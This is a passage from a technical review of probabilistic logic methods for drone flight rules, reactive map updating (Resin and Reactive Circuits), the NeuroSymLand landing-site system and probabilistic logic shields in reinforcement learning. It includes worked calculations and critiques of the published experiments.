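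$$P_\theta(x) = \int P(x + e)\, \delta(e \mid \theta)\, de$$

where $\delta$ is the learned distribution. Suppose the drone must stay more than 10 cm from a block and the planned path passes it at 15 cm. If the error towards the block has a standard deviation of 2 cm at low speed, the probability of compliance is 0.99. If it is 6 cm at high speed, the probability is 0.80, and a longer way round may be worth taking.

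The planner sums −log $P_\theta(x)$ over the points of a route, multiplies the sum by a weight, and adds penalties for other factors such as travel time. Unlike in an average, good points can't compensate for a bad one, and a point with probability zero has an infinite penalty. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the compliance penalty ranks routes by their probability of full compliance only if violations at different points are independent. This penalty also grows with the number of grid points, so the balance between compliance and travel time can depend on how fine the grid is.

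Kohaut and colleagues tested this system on a Crazyflie, a very small quadcopter, which flew back and forth between two landing pads in an indoor area with coloured blocks. The drone had to avoid red blocks, keep 10 cm from yellow ones and fly slower than 0.8 metres per second over green ones. An image-segmentation network located the blocks. For comparison, they flew the same drone with ProMis, using the same rules and map but no self-doubt. Each system made 15 flights at each of three target speeds: 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 metres per second.

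ProMis crashed in 11 of its 15 flights at the highest speed and in none of its 30 slower flights. It always took the short path between the yellow blocks, which was safe only when the drone could hold its course. The Constitutional Controller switched to longer paths at higher speeds and had no crashes in 45 flights. When it could also choose its speed, it slowed down before the green blocks and sped up afterwards. Both programs required the same distance from yellow blocks, so the improvement came from a better estimate of where the drone would be.

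These are the only flights on a physical drone in this line of work, and the setup left out some of the difficulties. The blocks stayed in place, the colours were easy to tell apart, and Kohaut and colleagues set the uncertainty of the block positions in advance. They also note that each new factor affecting the drone's errors may need its own calibration. The 15 fast flights are a small sample. Even if the true crash rate at that speed were 18 percent, 15 flights in a row would avoid a crash about one time in twenty.

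## Updating the flight-rule map in real time

A mission landscape describes one moment and goes out of date as soon as another aircraft enters the area. ProMis could update it only by recomputing the whole map, which took about 42 seconds for New York. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers more than a kilometre in that time. Kohaut and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that running time limited the use of ProMis in changing surroundings.

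Most of the recalculation is unnecessary. When a ship moves in the harbour, ordinary inference also recalculates the probabilities for parks, roads and hospitals, which haven't moved. *Reactive Knowledge Representation and Asynchronous Reasoning* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tools to avoid this. Resin is a probabilistic logic language whose programs stay connected to live data. Reactive Circuits evaluate those programs, store intermediate results, and recalculate only the results that depend on what has changed.

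### Signals and meaningful changes

A Resin program declares each of its inputs as a source signal, with a channel on which messages arrive and a type. This small illustrative program uses all four types:

```
park <- source("/map/park", Probability).
gap <- source("/radar/gap", Density).
charge <- source("/battery", Number).
halt <- source("/operator/halt", Boolean).
clear if park and gap > 100 and charge > 30 and not halt.
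clear -> target("/clear").
```

A Probability goes into the calculation unchanged, and a Boolean becomes 1 or 0. A comparison with a Number, such as a battery charge of 64 percent, is either true or false. A Density is a distribution, and a comparison turns it into a probability, as in ProMis. If the gap to the nearest drone is normally distributed with a mean of 120 m and a standard deviation of 10 m, it exceeds 100 m with probability 0.977. If the probability for the park is 0.9, the charge is sufficient and there is no order to halt, `clear` has probability 0.9 × 0.977, or about 0.88. The program sends this answer on the target channel.

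To prepare a program, Resin translates it into an answer set program and uses the Clingo solver to list every world in which the target holds. The starting formula is the sum of those worlds' probabilities, as in the table for the warehouse robot.

Many messages contain nothing new, so the system ignores small changes. For a numerical signal with stored value $s$, a new value $v$ counts as a meaningful change only if

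$$|s - v| > \epsilon$$

for a threshold $\epsilon$ that the user chooses. A slow drift can't escape this test forever, because the comparison is always with the last value the system accepted. If the threshold is 0.003 and each message adds 0.001, every fourth message triggers an update.

Converting distances into probabilities makes many signals change less. When the other drone moves from 180 m to 200 m away, the distribution of the distance changes with each message, but the probability that the drones are more than 100 m apart stays practically at 1.

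The threshold makes the answer less exact, as Kohaut and colleagues note. When the input probabilities are independent, the derivative of the answer with respect to any one of them lies between −1 and 1, so if $n$ inputs are each wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the answer is wrong by at most $n\epsilon$. This error can be large compared with a small risk. Suppose any of 21 hazards makes a situation unsafe, and each rises from probability 0 to 0.003. None of the changes exceeds the threshold, so the program still outputs a risk of 0, while the true value is 1 − 0.997²¹, or about 6 percent.

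If a sensor breaks and its messages stop arriving, the system keeps the last value, just as it would if nothing had changed. Resin's grammar has no way to declare that a value expires. An engineer could add a Number signal for the age of the latest message and a rule that requires that age to be under, say, one second, but some other process would have to keep sending the age.

### Grouping signals and moving them

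A Reactive Circuit splits the starting formula into smaller formulas and stores the result of each one. To decide where to split, it estimates how often each signal changes meaningfully. It measures the time between changes and passes it to a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a prediction with a noisy measurement according to how uncertain each is. It then sorts the signals into groups by frequency. With a group width of $h$, a signal with frequency $\lambda$ belongs to group $k$ if

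$$kh \le \lambda < (k+1)h$$

If each group is 2 Hz (two changes per second) wide, a signal that changes once a minute is in group 0 and one that changes five times a second is in group 2. The fast signals go near the root of the circuit, where the final answer comes out, and the slow ones go further down.

Kohaut and colleagues explain the benefit with a program that has three inputs. Its conclusion `d` holds if `a` and `b` are true and `c` is false, or if `b` and `c` are true and `a` is false. If we write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three probabilities, the starting formula is

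$$P(d) = a \, b \, (1-c) + (1-a) \, b \, c$$

This takes four multiplications and one addition. Like the paper, the count leaves out the subtractions, because it treats $1-a$ as an input of its own. Now suppose $a$ changes five times a second, and $b$ and $c$ once a second each. The circuit stores two intermediate results

$$m_1 = b(1-c), \qquad m_2 = bc$$

and computes

$$P(d) = a \, m_1 + (1-a) \, m_2$$

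Updating `d` after a change in $a$ now takes three operations instead of five. With $a$ = 0.3, $b$ = 0.5 and $c$ = 0.8, the stored results are 0.1 and 0.4, and `d` has probability 0.03 + 0.28 = 0.31. If $a$ rises to 0.6, the circuit reuses both stored results and gets 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.22. A change in $b$ or $c$ still requires all five operations.

The operation that moved $b$ and $c$ into the stored formulas is called drop. The reverse operation, lift, moves a signal back towards the root when it starts to change more often. Both rely on the distributive law, $x(y+z) = xy + xz$. Dropping $x$ turns the left side into the right side and lifting it does the opposite, so the answer stays the same. So if the filter puts a signal in the wrong group, the circuit takes longer but computes the same answer.

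After the published lift algorithm removes a signal from a lower formula, it updates the stored result by dividing it by the signal's current value. This fails if the value is zero, as it is for a false Boolean signal. An implementation can avoid the division by recalculating the stored result from its new formula.

### How much work this saves

Let $\lambda_n$ be the frequency of meaningful changes in signal $n$, $\omega_i$ the number of operations in formula $i$, and $\Omega$ the number in the whole circuit. $\text{Dep}(n)$ stands for all the formulas that depend on signal $n$, directly or through other formulas. Kohaut and colleagues define the efficiency gain as

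$$\rho_{\text{gain}} = \frac{\sum_n \lambda_n \, \Omega}{\sum_n \lambda_n \sum_{i \in \text{Dep}(n)} \omega_i}$$

The numerator is the number of operations per second if every change triggers a full recalculation, and the denominator is the number if the circuit recalculates only what depends on the change. In the three-signal program, the numerator is 7 × 5 = 35. The denominator is 5 × 3 for $a$ plus 2 × 5 for $b$ and $c$, or 25. The gain is 35/25 = 1.4, and it can't exceed 5/3 however often $a$ changes.

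The gain is never below 1, because the formulas that depend on one signal are at most all the formulas in the circuit. But the comparison is with recalculating the same circuit in full. A different circuit might need fewer operations to begin with. Here, someone could take out the common factor and write

$$P(d) = b \, \big( a(1-c) + (1-a)c \big)$$

which takes four operations for any change, or 28 per second, without storing anything. Most of the saving in this example is thus available from ordinary simplification. The formula also leaves out the work of tracking frequencies and rearranging the circuit.

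### The New York map

In *Right in Time*, Kohaut and colleagues used Resin and Reactive Circuits to keep a mission landscape of New York up to date. The map covered about 64 square kilometres with a grid of 200 × 200 points, so neighbouring points were about 40 m apart. Ship positions came from real recordings, replayed at their original pace. Simulated drones flew at 100 km/h between random destinations and three landing sites, and reported their positions twice a second.

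The rules permitted flight over water, over parks and near primary roads. A drone also had to stay more than 200 m from hospitals and more than 100 m from ships and other drones. One line permitted flight within 35 m of a primary road and the next permitted it within 15 m of a primary road, so the second line had no effect. Perhaps it was meant for a smaller type of road.

With a change threshold of 0.003, the system updated all 40,000 points about ten times a second. ProMis without Reactive Circuits took about 42 seconds per update on the same rules, so the new system was roughly 400 times as fast. Kohaut and colleagues attribute the speedup to the combination of vectorisation, splitting the formula and storing results, but they did not test the effect of removing each one separately.

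Vectorisation means applying the same operation to a whole array of numbers at once. Each Resin signal holds the values for all 40,000 points, and one circuit processes them together. ProMis instead writes out programs for small batches of points and calls a solver on each batch. Its API defaults to ten points per batch, which would mean 4,000 solver calls for this map, spread over several processor cores. Each call repeats much of the same preparation, even though the rules are the same for every point.

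A rough count suggests that this repeated preparation accounts for most of the 42 seconds. The New York program requires at least one of four permission conditions and all three safety distances to hold. Even if the compiler treats these seven conditions as separate facts, only 15 worlds satisfy the program. Calculating their total probability takes 104 operations per point, or about 4 million for the whole map, which a desktop processor can do in a few milliseconds without storing any intermediate result. Converting distances into probabilities takes more time, but a vectorised program could do that quickly too.

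If this estimate is right, vectorising ProMis alone would have produced most of the speed-up. Kohaut and colleagues had already suggested moving inference to hardware that processes many values at once in the first ProMis paper. Storing results may still help, though the New York test doesn't measure how much. For example, the system could keep the combined probability for roads, parks and hospitals while the ships and drones move.

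The two running times may also cover different work. The faster one is the time the circuit took, but Kohaut and colleagues don't specify whether the 42 seconds include estimating the map distributions, which takes about half of ProMis' total running time. If the 42 seconds do include it, the speed-up for evaluating the rules is closer to 200.

### Seven drones and two million worlds

A second experiment, in Kohaut and colleagues' paper on Resin, separates restructuring from storing results. Seven drones in AirSim, a detailed flight simulator, flew random journeys over a suburb from a shared parking area and back. The program received a distribution for the distance between each pair of drones. Its one rule classed the situation as unsafe if any two drones were less than 25 m apart.

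Seven drones form 21 pairs, and each pair is either too close or not. Only one of the 2²¹ possible worlds is safe, the one in which every pair is far enough apart. The starting formula therefore adds up the probabilities of the other 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 worlds.

Kohaut and colleagues compared three ways of computing this sum. The first recalculated the starting formula after every change. The second rearranged the circuit by frequency and was much faster, even though it still recalculated the whole circuit. The third also reused stored results and was several orders of magnitude faster than the first. The comparison involved computing a single answer rather than a map, so these gains don't come from processing many locations together.

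The first method is a very slow baseline, however. If $p_1, \dots, p_{21}$ are the probabilities that each pair is too close, and we assume as the program does that the pairs are independent, then

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{21} (1 - p_i)$$

This gives the same answer as summing over two million worlds. The table compares the arithmetic needed after one distance changes, again treating each $1-p_i$ as given.

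| Method | Operations after one change |
|---|---|
| Add up all unsafe worlds | 44,040,170 |
| Compile the rule into a chain of "this pair, or else one of the others" | 40 |
| Multiply the 21 safe probabilities and subtract from 1 | 21 |
| The same product as a balanced tree with stored results | at most 6 |

The chain in the second row has the same form as the warehouse robot's circuit, and knowledge compilation can find it for a simple "or". Kohaut and colleagues mention that programs are usually compiled this way, but leave the step out to keep the explanation general. That is reasonable for explaining the method, but the experiment therefore doesn't show that Reactive Circuits are faster than an ordinary compiled circuit. A fairer test would start from a compiled circuit and measure what frequency grouping adds. The last row of the table suggests that storing results would still save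 some arithmetic, though going from 21 operations to 6 makes no practical difference to a drone.

A set of rules with many overlapping conditions may have no such shortcut, and then the savings could be substantial. Kohaut and colleagues also tested a synthetic problem with 100,000 worlds, each involving 1,000 of 2,000 signals. Dividing the signals into more groups generally reduced the computing time, although the speed-up didn't rise steadily. They gave the circuit the correct frequencies, so the results didn't include errors by the Kalman filter. In a separate test, the filter put more signals in the wrong group when the groups were narrower.

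In the seven-drone test, the circuit had one layer for fast signals and one for slow ones, and its running time rose with the number of signals in the fast layer. If 5 of the 21 pairs change often, grouping the worlds by the state of those pairs leaves 32 combinations to add up after a fast change. If 15 pairs change often, there are 32,768. Kohaut and colleagues found that the distances changed most often when drones headed for the same area or returned to the parking area. The warning therefore takes longest to compute when a collision is most likely. The 21-term product takes the same time however many pairs are moving.

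### Memory and compilation

Stored results take up memory, and in the synthetic test, finer grouping increased both memory use and the number of layers. For a map, each stored result is a whole array. With 40,000 points and eight bytes per number, one array takes 320 kilobytes, so a program with a thousand stored results would need 320 megabytes. The New York rules need only a few stored results, but a longer set of rules or a finer grid could use too much memory for a drone's small onboard computer.

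The compilation step is a more serious limit. Clingo has to list every world in which the target holds before the circuit can start. An eighth drone would add seven pairs to the collision program, raising the number of worlds from about 2 million to 268 million. With ten drones, it would be about 35 trillion. Restructuring can't help, because it begins only once the list exists. Kohaut and colleagues acknowledge in the New York study that the initial compilation can be computationally demanding for very large sets of rules.

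The New York program avoids this growth by using the distance to the nearest drone as a single signal. Adding a drone changes that signal's values but not the program. This works because the rule treats all drones alike. If a rule applied only to police drones, the program would need a separate signal for them and would have to be recompiled, as after any edit to the rules. Changing the boundary of an area that already has a signal requires only new data.

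### Average speed and deadlines

A map that averages ten updates a second can still take longer than a tenth of a second over some of them, so a drone whose safety depends on the map needs a guaranteed limit on update time. Two drones flying towards each other, each at 100 km/h, close a gap of 100 m in 1.8 seconds. If each reports its position every half second and the map takes another tenth of a second to update, they may be 33 m closer before the map shows the problem. This still leaves time to react, but if a single update takes two seconds, the drones could collide before it finishes.

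In New York, the running time jumped whenever new ship data arrived. Kohaut and colleagues report means and standard deviations, but meeting a deadline depends on the longest possible running time. The jumps probably occur because the design puts rarely changing signals furthest from the root, where a change can invalidate most of the stored results. A ship's position isn't usually urgent, but an airspace closure also changes rarely, and a drone inside the closed area needs the update at once.

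Several signals can also change together, and the circuit may have to rearrange itself during the flight. A signal whose frequency hovers near the boundary between two groups could trigger repeated rearrangements, and Kohaut and colleagues note that the filter needs careful tuning to stay stable. The efficiency formula leaves out these delays because it averages over changes and counts only arithmetic. Both experiments ran on a desktop processor.

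Aircraft control software usually handles deadlines with synchronous languages, in which a program runs in regular cycles. According to *Reactive probabilistic programming*, engineers routinely use languages such as Lustre, Esterel and SCADE for fly-by-wire and engine control. These languages can guarantee that a program runs with bounded resources. Baudart, Mandel and colleagues (2020) point out that ordinary probabilistic languages don't offer this guarantee. *Reactive probabilistic programming* presents ProbZelus, a synchronous probabilistic language that lets a controller update its estimates as part of its normal cycle.

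Resin instead responds to messages whenever they arrive. To give it a deadline, an engineer would have to limit the size of the circuit and the rate of messages, then time an update in which every input changes while the circuit rearranges itself. The drone would also need a safe default, such as slowing down or hovering, for updates that arrive late. For a short program like the New York one, it may be simpler to keep one fixed vectorised circuit and recalculate all of it ten times a second. This takes more arithmetic on average, but the amount is the same in every cycle, however many drones have moved.

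## Choosing a drone landing site with written hazard rules

Maps and reported positions can show where a drone may fly, but the drone needs its own camera to detect a bicycle someone has just left where it is about to land. NeuroSymLand, a system from Macquarie University in Sydney, proposes landing sites using pictures from a single downward-facing camera, without a painted marker on the ground. A neural network labels each picture, and written rules in the logic language Scallop determine which regions are hazardous. *Bridging Perception and Reasoning* (Qian, Schroder and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version, and *NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest. The researchers tested the system in simulation and on a small computer of the kind a drone can carry, but not in flight.

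### From a picture to logical facts

The network is SegFormer-B0, a small image-segmentation model compressed by storing its parameters as 8-bit integers. For each pixel, it estimates the probability of each of 19 classes, including paved area, grass, water, roof, person, tree and "unlabeled".

Ordinary image-processing code then joins neighbouring pixels with the same label into regions, discards very small regions, and measures the area, shape and centre of the rest. It also estimates flatness and slope indirectly, because the system has no depth sensor. Finally, it compares pairs of regions to find which are near each other, which touch, and which contain others.

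The result is a scene graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are relations between them. Every node and edge becomes a probabilistic fact, such as `0.9::paved_area(r)` or `0.7::near_to(r, p)`. The object labels are neural predicates whose network was trained separately from the rules. The relations come from geometric formulas, so they need no training data, but an error in a region's outline also produces a wrong distance.

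### One region under the rules

Qian and colleagues print thirteen representative rules in the 2025 paper. This shortened program uses some of them, plus a rule about people that appears in their rule traces:

```
landable_area(x) :- paved_area(x) or dirt(x) or grass(x).
hazard(x) :- landable_area(x), person(y), near_to(x, y).
hazard(x) :- landable_area(x), tree(y), near_to(x, y).
hazard(x) :- landable_area(x), rough_surface(x).
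safe(x) :- landable_area(x), not hazard(x).
```

Suppose the network gives a region a 0.9 probability of being paved and a 0.1 probability of being gravel. The first rule does not accept gravel as landable. A person and a tree may be nearby, and the surface may be rough. Each way of deriving a hazard is called a proof, and its weight is the product of the probabilities of its facts.

| Proof of a hazard | Probabilities of its facts | Weight |
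|---|---|---|
| Paved, person, person is near | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.504 |
| Paved, tree, tree is near | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.324 |
| Paved, rough surface | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.090 |

As with the warehouse robot, adding the weights would count some worlds more than once. If the facts are independent, the region is safe when it is paved and all three hazards are absent:

$$P(\text{safe}) = 0.9 \times (1 - 0.56)(1 - 0.36)(1 - 0.1) \approx 0.228$$

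The probability of a hazard is 0.672. The remaining 0.1 of the probability covers cases where the region is gravel, so it is neither hazardous nor safe under these rules. If the required safety score is 0.5, the drone would reject the site.

The 2025 paper instead combines the proofs as if they were independent and subtracts the resulting risk from 1. Here the risk is 0.695 and the score is 0.305. The risk is slightly too high because all three proofs share the fact that the region is paved. A more serious problem is that the score rises when the network assigns a lower probability to pavement. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the weight of every hazard proof falls too, and the score rises to 0.561, so the site now passes. Under the rule for `safe`, the probability would correctly fall to 0.127. In the 2026 paper, a candidate region has to satisfy `landable_area` first, but this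 prevents the problem only if that check requires a high probability.

### Checking several frames and ranking the sites

A region that passes the rules in one frame may fail in the next, because segmentation labels flicker. NeuroSymLand therefore accepts a region only if the rules flag no hazard in any of the last $T$ frames and its position and area stay stable. This is cautious, since detecting a person in a single frame is enough to exclude a site. It helps much less when the network repeats a mistake, because a roof labeled as pavement in every frame will pass every time.

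The remaining sites get a score for the particular mission:

$$\text{score} = g \times (w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots)$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the site passed the checks and 0 otherwise, each $f$ is a feature of the site scaled from 0 to 1, and each $w$ is a weight that depends on the mission. Suppose two sites pass the checks. The first has 0.9 for clear space and 0.2 for closeness to the target, and the second has 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first site scores higher, 0.76 to 0.58. If an emergency setting swaps the weights, the second scores higher, 0.82 to 0.34. An operator can change these priorities without retraining the network or weakening the hazard rules. However, if no site passes, every score is zero, so a drone with a nearly empty battery can't use the scores to choose the least dangerous site.

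### How a language model drafts the rules

Few landing experts can write Scallop, so Qian and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model draft the rules. They gave it the permitted vocabulary, the current rules and labelled landing examples. Before drafting began, experts checked the scene graphs against the pictures so they wouldn't try to fix a segmentation mistake by changing a rule.

The system then ran each draft on the scene graphs. Experts reviewed which regions it marked as safe and which rules had applied, and described any mistakes in ordinary language, such as an overly strict distance limit or a missing constraint. Their comments became part of the next prompt. In a longer version of the paper, Qian and colleagues report that this usually took at most two rounds. The rules are finalized before the drone uses them, and no language model runs during landing.

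The experts mostly judged results and summaries of the rules that had applied, so they could notice a missing rule only if a picture contained the hazard it should have covered. The 72 pictures came from the Semantic Drone Dataset. People appeared in 71 percent of them, but vehicles appeared in only 20 percent, or about 14 pictures. The researchers added some synthetic edge cases.

Reading the rules can expose other gaps. One of the thirteen printed rules makes a car inside a paved area a hazard. The next rule covers people, dogs, bicycles and cars in paved areas, so the first is redundant. Neither covers a person inside a grass area, although grass is landable. In the complete program, the rule about nearby people may cover this case, if `near_to` also holds for a person inside the region. An engineer would have to check that definition, which would take minutes with a made-up scene.

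### What a rule trace shows

Scallop can return the proofs it used for each conclusion. In the debugging mode described in Scallop's *Debugging Proofs*, a proof is a list of numbered facts, each marked true or false, and the programmer has to assign the numbers. NeuroSymLand connects these facts to regions in the picture. In a skateboard park scene, one proof for zone 65 contained the facts that the zone was paved, region 89 was a person, and the two were near each other. This proof had a weight of 0.888, and another, about a nearby obstacle, had a weight of 0.778.

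An operator can check whether region 89 is a person. If it is a shadow, the network made the mistake. If it is a person standing far enough away, the distance limit needs changing. But a weight of zero for the swimming-pool rule could mean that there is no pool or that the network missed it, so the operator still has to compare the trace with the picture.

Most of the evidence for interpretability comes from this one scene. Qian and colleagues counted the frames in which each rule applied: nine for the rule about people, four each for those about obstacles and walls, and one for a rule about vegetation. These counts measure the program's behaviour, not whether people understand it better. The comparison with a language model's written explanation also uses the skateboard park. Nobody tested whether traces helped operators find more errors or find them faster.

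### Results in 72 simulated scenes

The main test used 72 scenes in the AirSim simulator, with five runs of each method per scene. A landing site counted as a success if the proposed point lay inside a zone that people had marked as safe. Qian and colleagues compared NeuroSymLand with four other methods:

- PEACE adjusts text prompts for a segmentation model to find safe ground.
- SegOpticalFlow judges sites partly by the apparent motion between frames.
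- SafeUAV is a compact network that estimates depth and marks safe areas.
- LLMExplain asks a vision-language model, Phi-3.5 Vision, to choose a site and explain why.

The paper also tests a variant of NeuroSymLand with deterministic rules. The last two columns give the distance in pixels from the proposed point to the nearest obstacle.

| Method | Safe site | Wrong site | No site | Median distance | 20th percentile |
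|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSymLand | 61 | 11 | 0 | 119.6 | 28.0 |
| Deterministic variant | 58 | 13 | 1 | 104.6 | 41.4 |
| PEACE | 57 | 15 | 0 | 84.4 | 42.4 |
| SegOpticalFlow | 53 | 10 | 9 | 159.4 | 51.2 |
| SafeUAV | 47 | 25 | 0 | 74.5 | 18.4 |
| LLMExplain | 37 | 35 | 0 | 52.0 | 13.0 |

NeuroSymLand found the most safe sites, but it proposed a site in every scene and was wrong in 11. SegOpticalFlow proposed one fewer wrong site because it sometimes proposed none. If a drone can keep flying and look elsewhere, proposing no site is often better than proposing a wrong one.

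Its safety margins were also uneven. The median distance was the second largest, but a fifth of the distances were 28 pixels or less, and PEACE, SegOpticalFlow and the deterministic variant all had a smaller share of distances that short. The methods succeeded in different scenes, which may explain part of the difference. Pixel distances are also hard to compare, because the same number of pixels covers more ground when the camera is higher.

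The scoring may have been unfair to PEACE and SafeUAV. Both mark safe areas instead of choosing a point, so the researchers used the centroid of the largest area as the landing point. If a safe lawn surrounds a swimming pool, its centroid can be in the pool even though the method marked the pool as unsafe. Choosing the point furthest from the edge of the safe area would avoid this.

NeuroSymLand succeeded in 61 of 72 scenes, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 75 to 91 percent for its success rate, assuming the scenes are a random sample. Its leads over SafeUAV and LLMExplain are too large to explain by chance. Its lead over PEACE is only four scenes. Even if the two methods had different outcomes in only those four, equally good methods would produce that result one time in sixteen. The test is also far too small to show that a landing system's failure rate is low enough,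 because a system with no failures in 72 scenes could still fail about 4 percent of the time.

The experts wrote the rules using 72 drone photographs, and the tests used a separate set of 72 simulated scenes. Qian and colleagues compared the two sets using an image-recognition network and found clear differences. This makes it unlikely that the rules simply fit the test layouts. However, SegFormer was fine-tuned on the dataset that supplied the photographs, so the experts may have worked with cleaner scene graphs than the drone would get in a new place.

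The researchers blame most of the 11 failures on the network. In one scene, it labelled paved ground as gravel and some pipes as pavement, and no method found a safe site. In an earlier test, it labelled a roof as flat ground, so a rule against landing on roofs had no effect. A simulator can supply the correct label for every pixel, so running the same rules on those labels would show how many failures were due to perception.

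### What probability added

The deterministic variant treats each condition as simply true or false. It had three fewer successes than the full system, although the text of the longer paper gives the difference as four. A difference of three scenes is very little evidence, because if two equally good methods disagree on exactly three scenes, a particular one of them has a one in eight chance of winning all three.

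The two sets of rules also differ in how they were written. Qian and colleagues describe the deterministic rules as hand-crafted, while a language model drafted the probabilistic ones and experts corrected them. Some of the three extra successes could come from better rules rather than from using probability. A cleaner test would keep the Scallop program and round every input probability to 0 or 1.

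Reasoning with probabilities can be expected to help somewhat, because rounding each one to true or false can hide the combined risk. Suppose two independent hazards each have a probability of 0.4. Rounding turns both into "false" and the site passes, even though the probability of at least one hazard is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. In the 2025 test, on 30 landing zones under varying weather, the distance from obstacles was 112.8 pixels with the probabilistic variant and 73.5 with the deterministic one. In the 2026 test, the gap between the medians was much smaller, and the deterministic variant was ahead at the 20th percentile.

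### Time and memory on the drone's computer

Qian and colleagues ran 100 trials with recorded simulator images on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with 8 GB of memory. Processing one frame took about 1.04 seconds. Building the scene graph took 557 milliseconds, perception 424, the ranking 42 and the rules 20, so making the rules faster would hardly reduce the total time.

SafeUAV needed 125 milliseconds per frame and SegOpticalFlow needed 861. NeuroSymLand used 5.6 GB of memory, slightly more than those two, while PEACE and LLMExplain ran out of memory. The 2026 paper reports NeuroSymLand's power use as 12.3 watts, but earlier versions report 1.23, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.

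Checking several frames makes the delay longer. At one frame per second, five frames take about five seconds, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 7 metres in that time. The test scenes contained few moving objects, so they provide little evidence of whether the drone would notice someone walking onto the site in time.

### When a missed object becomes permission to land

The last rule in the program calls a landable region safe if no hazard can be derived. In the example above, the person brings the probability of safety down to 0.228. If the network misses the person entirely, there is no `person` fact and no proof based on it. The probability rises to

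$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.36)(1 - 0.1) \approx 0.518$$

and the site passes the threshold of 0.5. Nothing in the trace would indicate that a person was missing.

Other components can cause this too. The image-processing step discards small regions to remove specks of wrong labels, such as a false patch of water on a car park, but it can also discard a person seen from high up. An object outside the 19 classes may end up as "unlabeled", and none of the printed rules makes unlabeled ground a hazard. If a spelling mistake makes a hazard rule refer to a fact that the perception software never produces, and the compiler doesn't report an error, the rule never applies.

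An engineer can reduce the risk by requiring positive evidence as well:

```
safe(x) :- landable_area(x), is_flat_surface(x),
           known_surroundings(x), not hazard(x).
```

The first added condition is already in NeuroSymLand's vocabulary. The second would be new and hold only if the software had confidently identified almost everything within a set distance of the site. Unlabelled or doubtful patches would count against landing. The drone would reject more good sites, and it would still accept a site where the network had confidently mislabelled a person-sized patch as grass.

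### Keeping only the strongest proofs

Scallop can save time by keeping only the $k$ proofs with the highest weights at each step and applying weighted model counting to those. The language's main paper, *Scallop* (2023), recommends $k = 3$ as usually a good compromise between speed and learning performance, but that does not make it a safe choice for a landing drone.

For a hazard, as for the warehouse robot's stopping rule, leaving out weaker proofs can only lower the computed probability. The loss is often small. In a path-finding example in *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010), one proof gives 0.72, three give 0.828, and all of them give 0.831. But if ten people stand around a landing site, each with an independent 0.1 probability of being too close, the true risk is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, while the three strongest proofs give 0.27.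 The safety score, which is 1 minus the risk, is then 0.73 instead of 0.35. The error is largest in crowds, where an unsafe landing could hurt more people.

If the program queries `safe` directly, the direction of the error can change. Scallop first shortens the list of hazard proofs, which makes the site look safer. It then turns "no hazard" into a list of ways for every remaining hazard to be absent and shortens that list too, which makes the site look less safe. The results for the example region are as follows.

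| Proofs kept | Probability of a hazard | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.270 |
| 2 | 0.647 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.672 | 0.214 |
| All | 0.672 | 0.228 |

With one or two proofs, the computed probability of safety is too high. With three proofs, Scallop keeps every hazard but drops some of the ways to avoid them, so the probability is slightly too low. An engineer can't tell from $k$ alone which error will be larger.

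*Lazy Explanation-Based Approximation for Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2015) describes a more cautious approximation, in which proofs of a statement give a lower limit on its probability and proofs of its negation give an upper limit. For landing, the program should keep the full list of possible hazards and search for the most probable cases in which all of them are absent. Stopping this search early can make the drone reject a good site, but it can't make the drone accept a bad one by leaving out a hazard the camera detected.

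## Shielding a learning agent with probabilistic safety rules

The drones in the previous sections follow behaviour that somebody designed. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its behaviour by trial and error. It observes the current state, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and over many episodes the agent adjusts the policy to collect more reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the balance between exploitation, which means taking the best actions found so far, and exploration, which means trying new ones. Exploration is a problem for a car because the agent may try accelerating towards an obstacle.

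A shield is a component that blocks dangerous actions or makes them less likely, both during and after training. Conventional shields block dangerous actions using a model of the environment called a Markov decision process, which gives the probabilities of the possible next states for every state and action. Before each action, the shield checks whether the action could lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable, and if so replaces it with a permitted one.

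Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, within its model, such a shield keeps the agent from ever reaching a bad state and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. But it also blocks any action with even a tiny chance of leading to a bad state, which may be most actions in an uncertain world.

Heck and colleagues prove that when a limited risk is allowed, no shield can both keep the risk within the limit and avoid interfering with acceptable policies. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the permitted risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms is acceptable, whichever room that is. A shield that never interferes with acceptable policies therefore has to allow both fatal actions, so it also allows a policy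 that takes both and is certain to destroy the robot.

### Multiplying each action by its safety

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shield that doesn't limit total risk but works without a full model of the environment. A person only has to write rules for what makes an action dangerous, and neural networks supply the facts those rules use.

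Their example is a car at an intersection, with an obstacle probably ahead and possibly another on the right. AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), which Yang wrote, gives all three crash rules:

```
0.1::act(nothing); 0.5::act(accelerate); 0.1::act(brake);
    0.1::act(left); 0.2::act(right).
0.8::obstacle(front).
0.2::obstacle(left).
0.5::obstacle(right).
0.9::crash :- obstacle(front), act(accelerate).
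0.4::crash :- obstacle(left), act(left).
0.4::crash :- obstacle(right), act(right).
safe :- \+ crash.
```

The first statement is the agent's policy, written as mutually exclusive alternatives. The next three lines are neural predicates. A number in front of a rule is the probability that its conclusion follows when its conditions hold. If the car accelerates, it crashes with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so accelerating is safe with probability 0.28.

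Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the original probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The shield multiplies it by the probability that the action is safe, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

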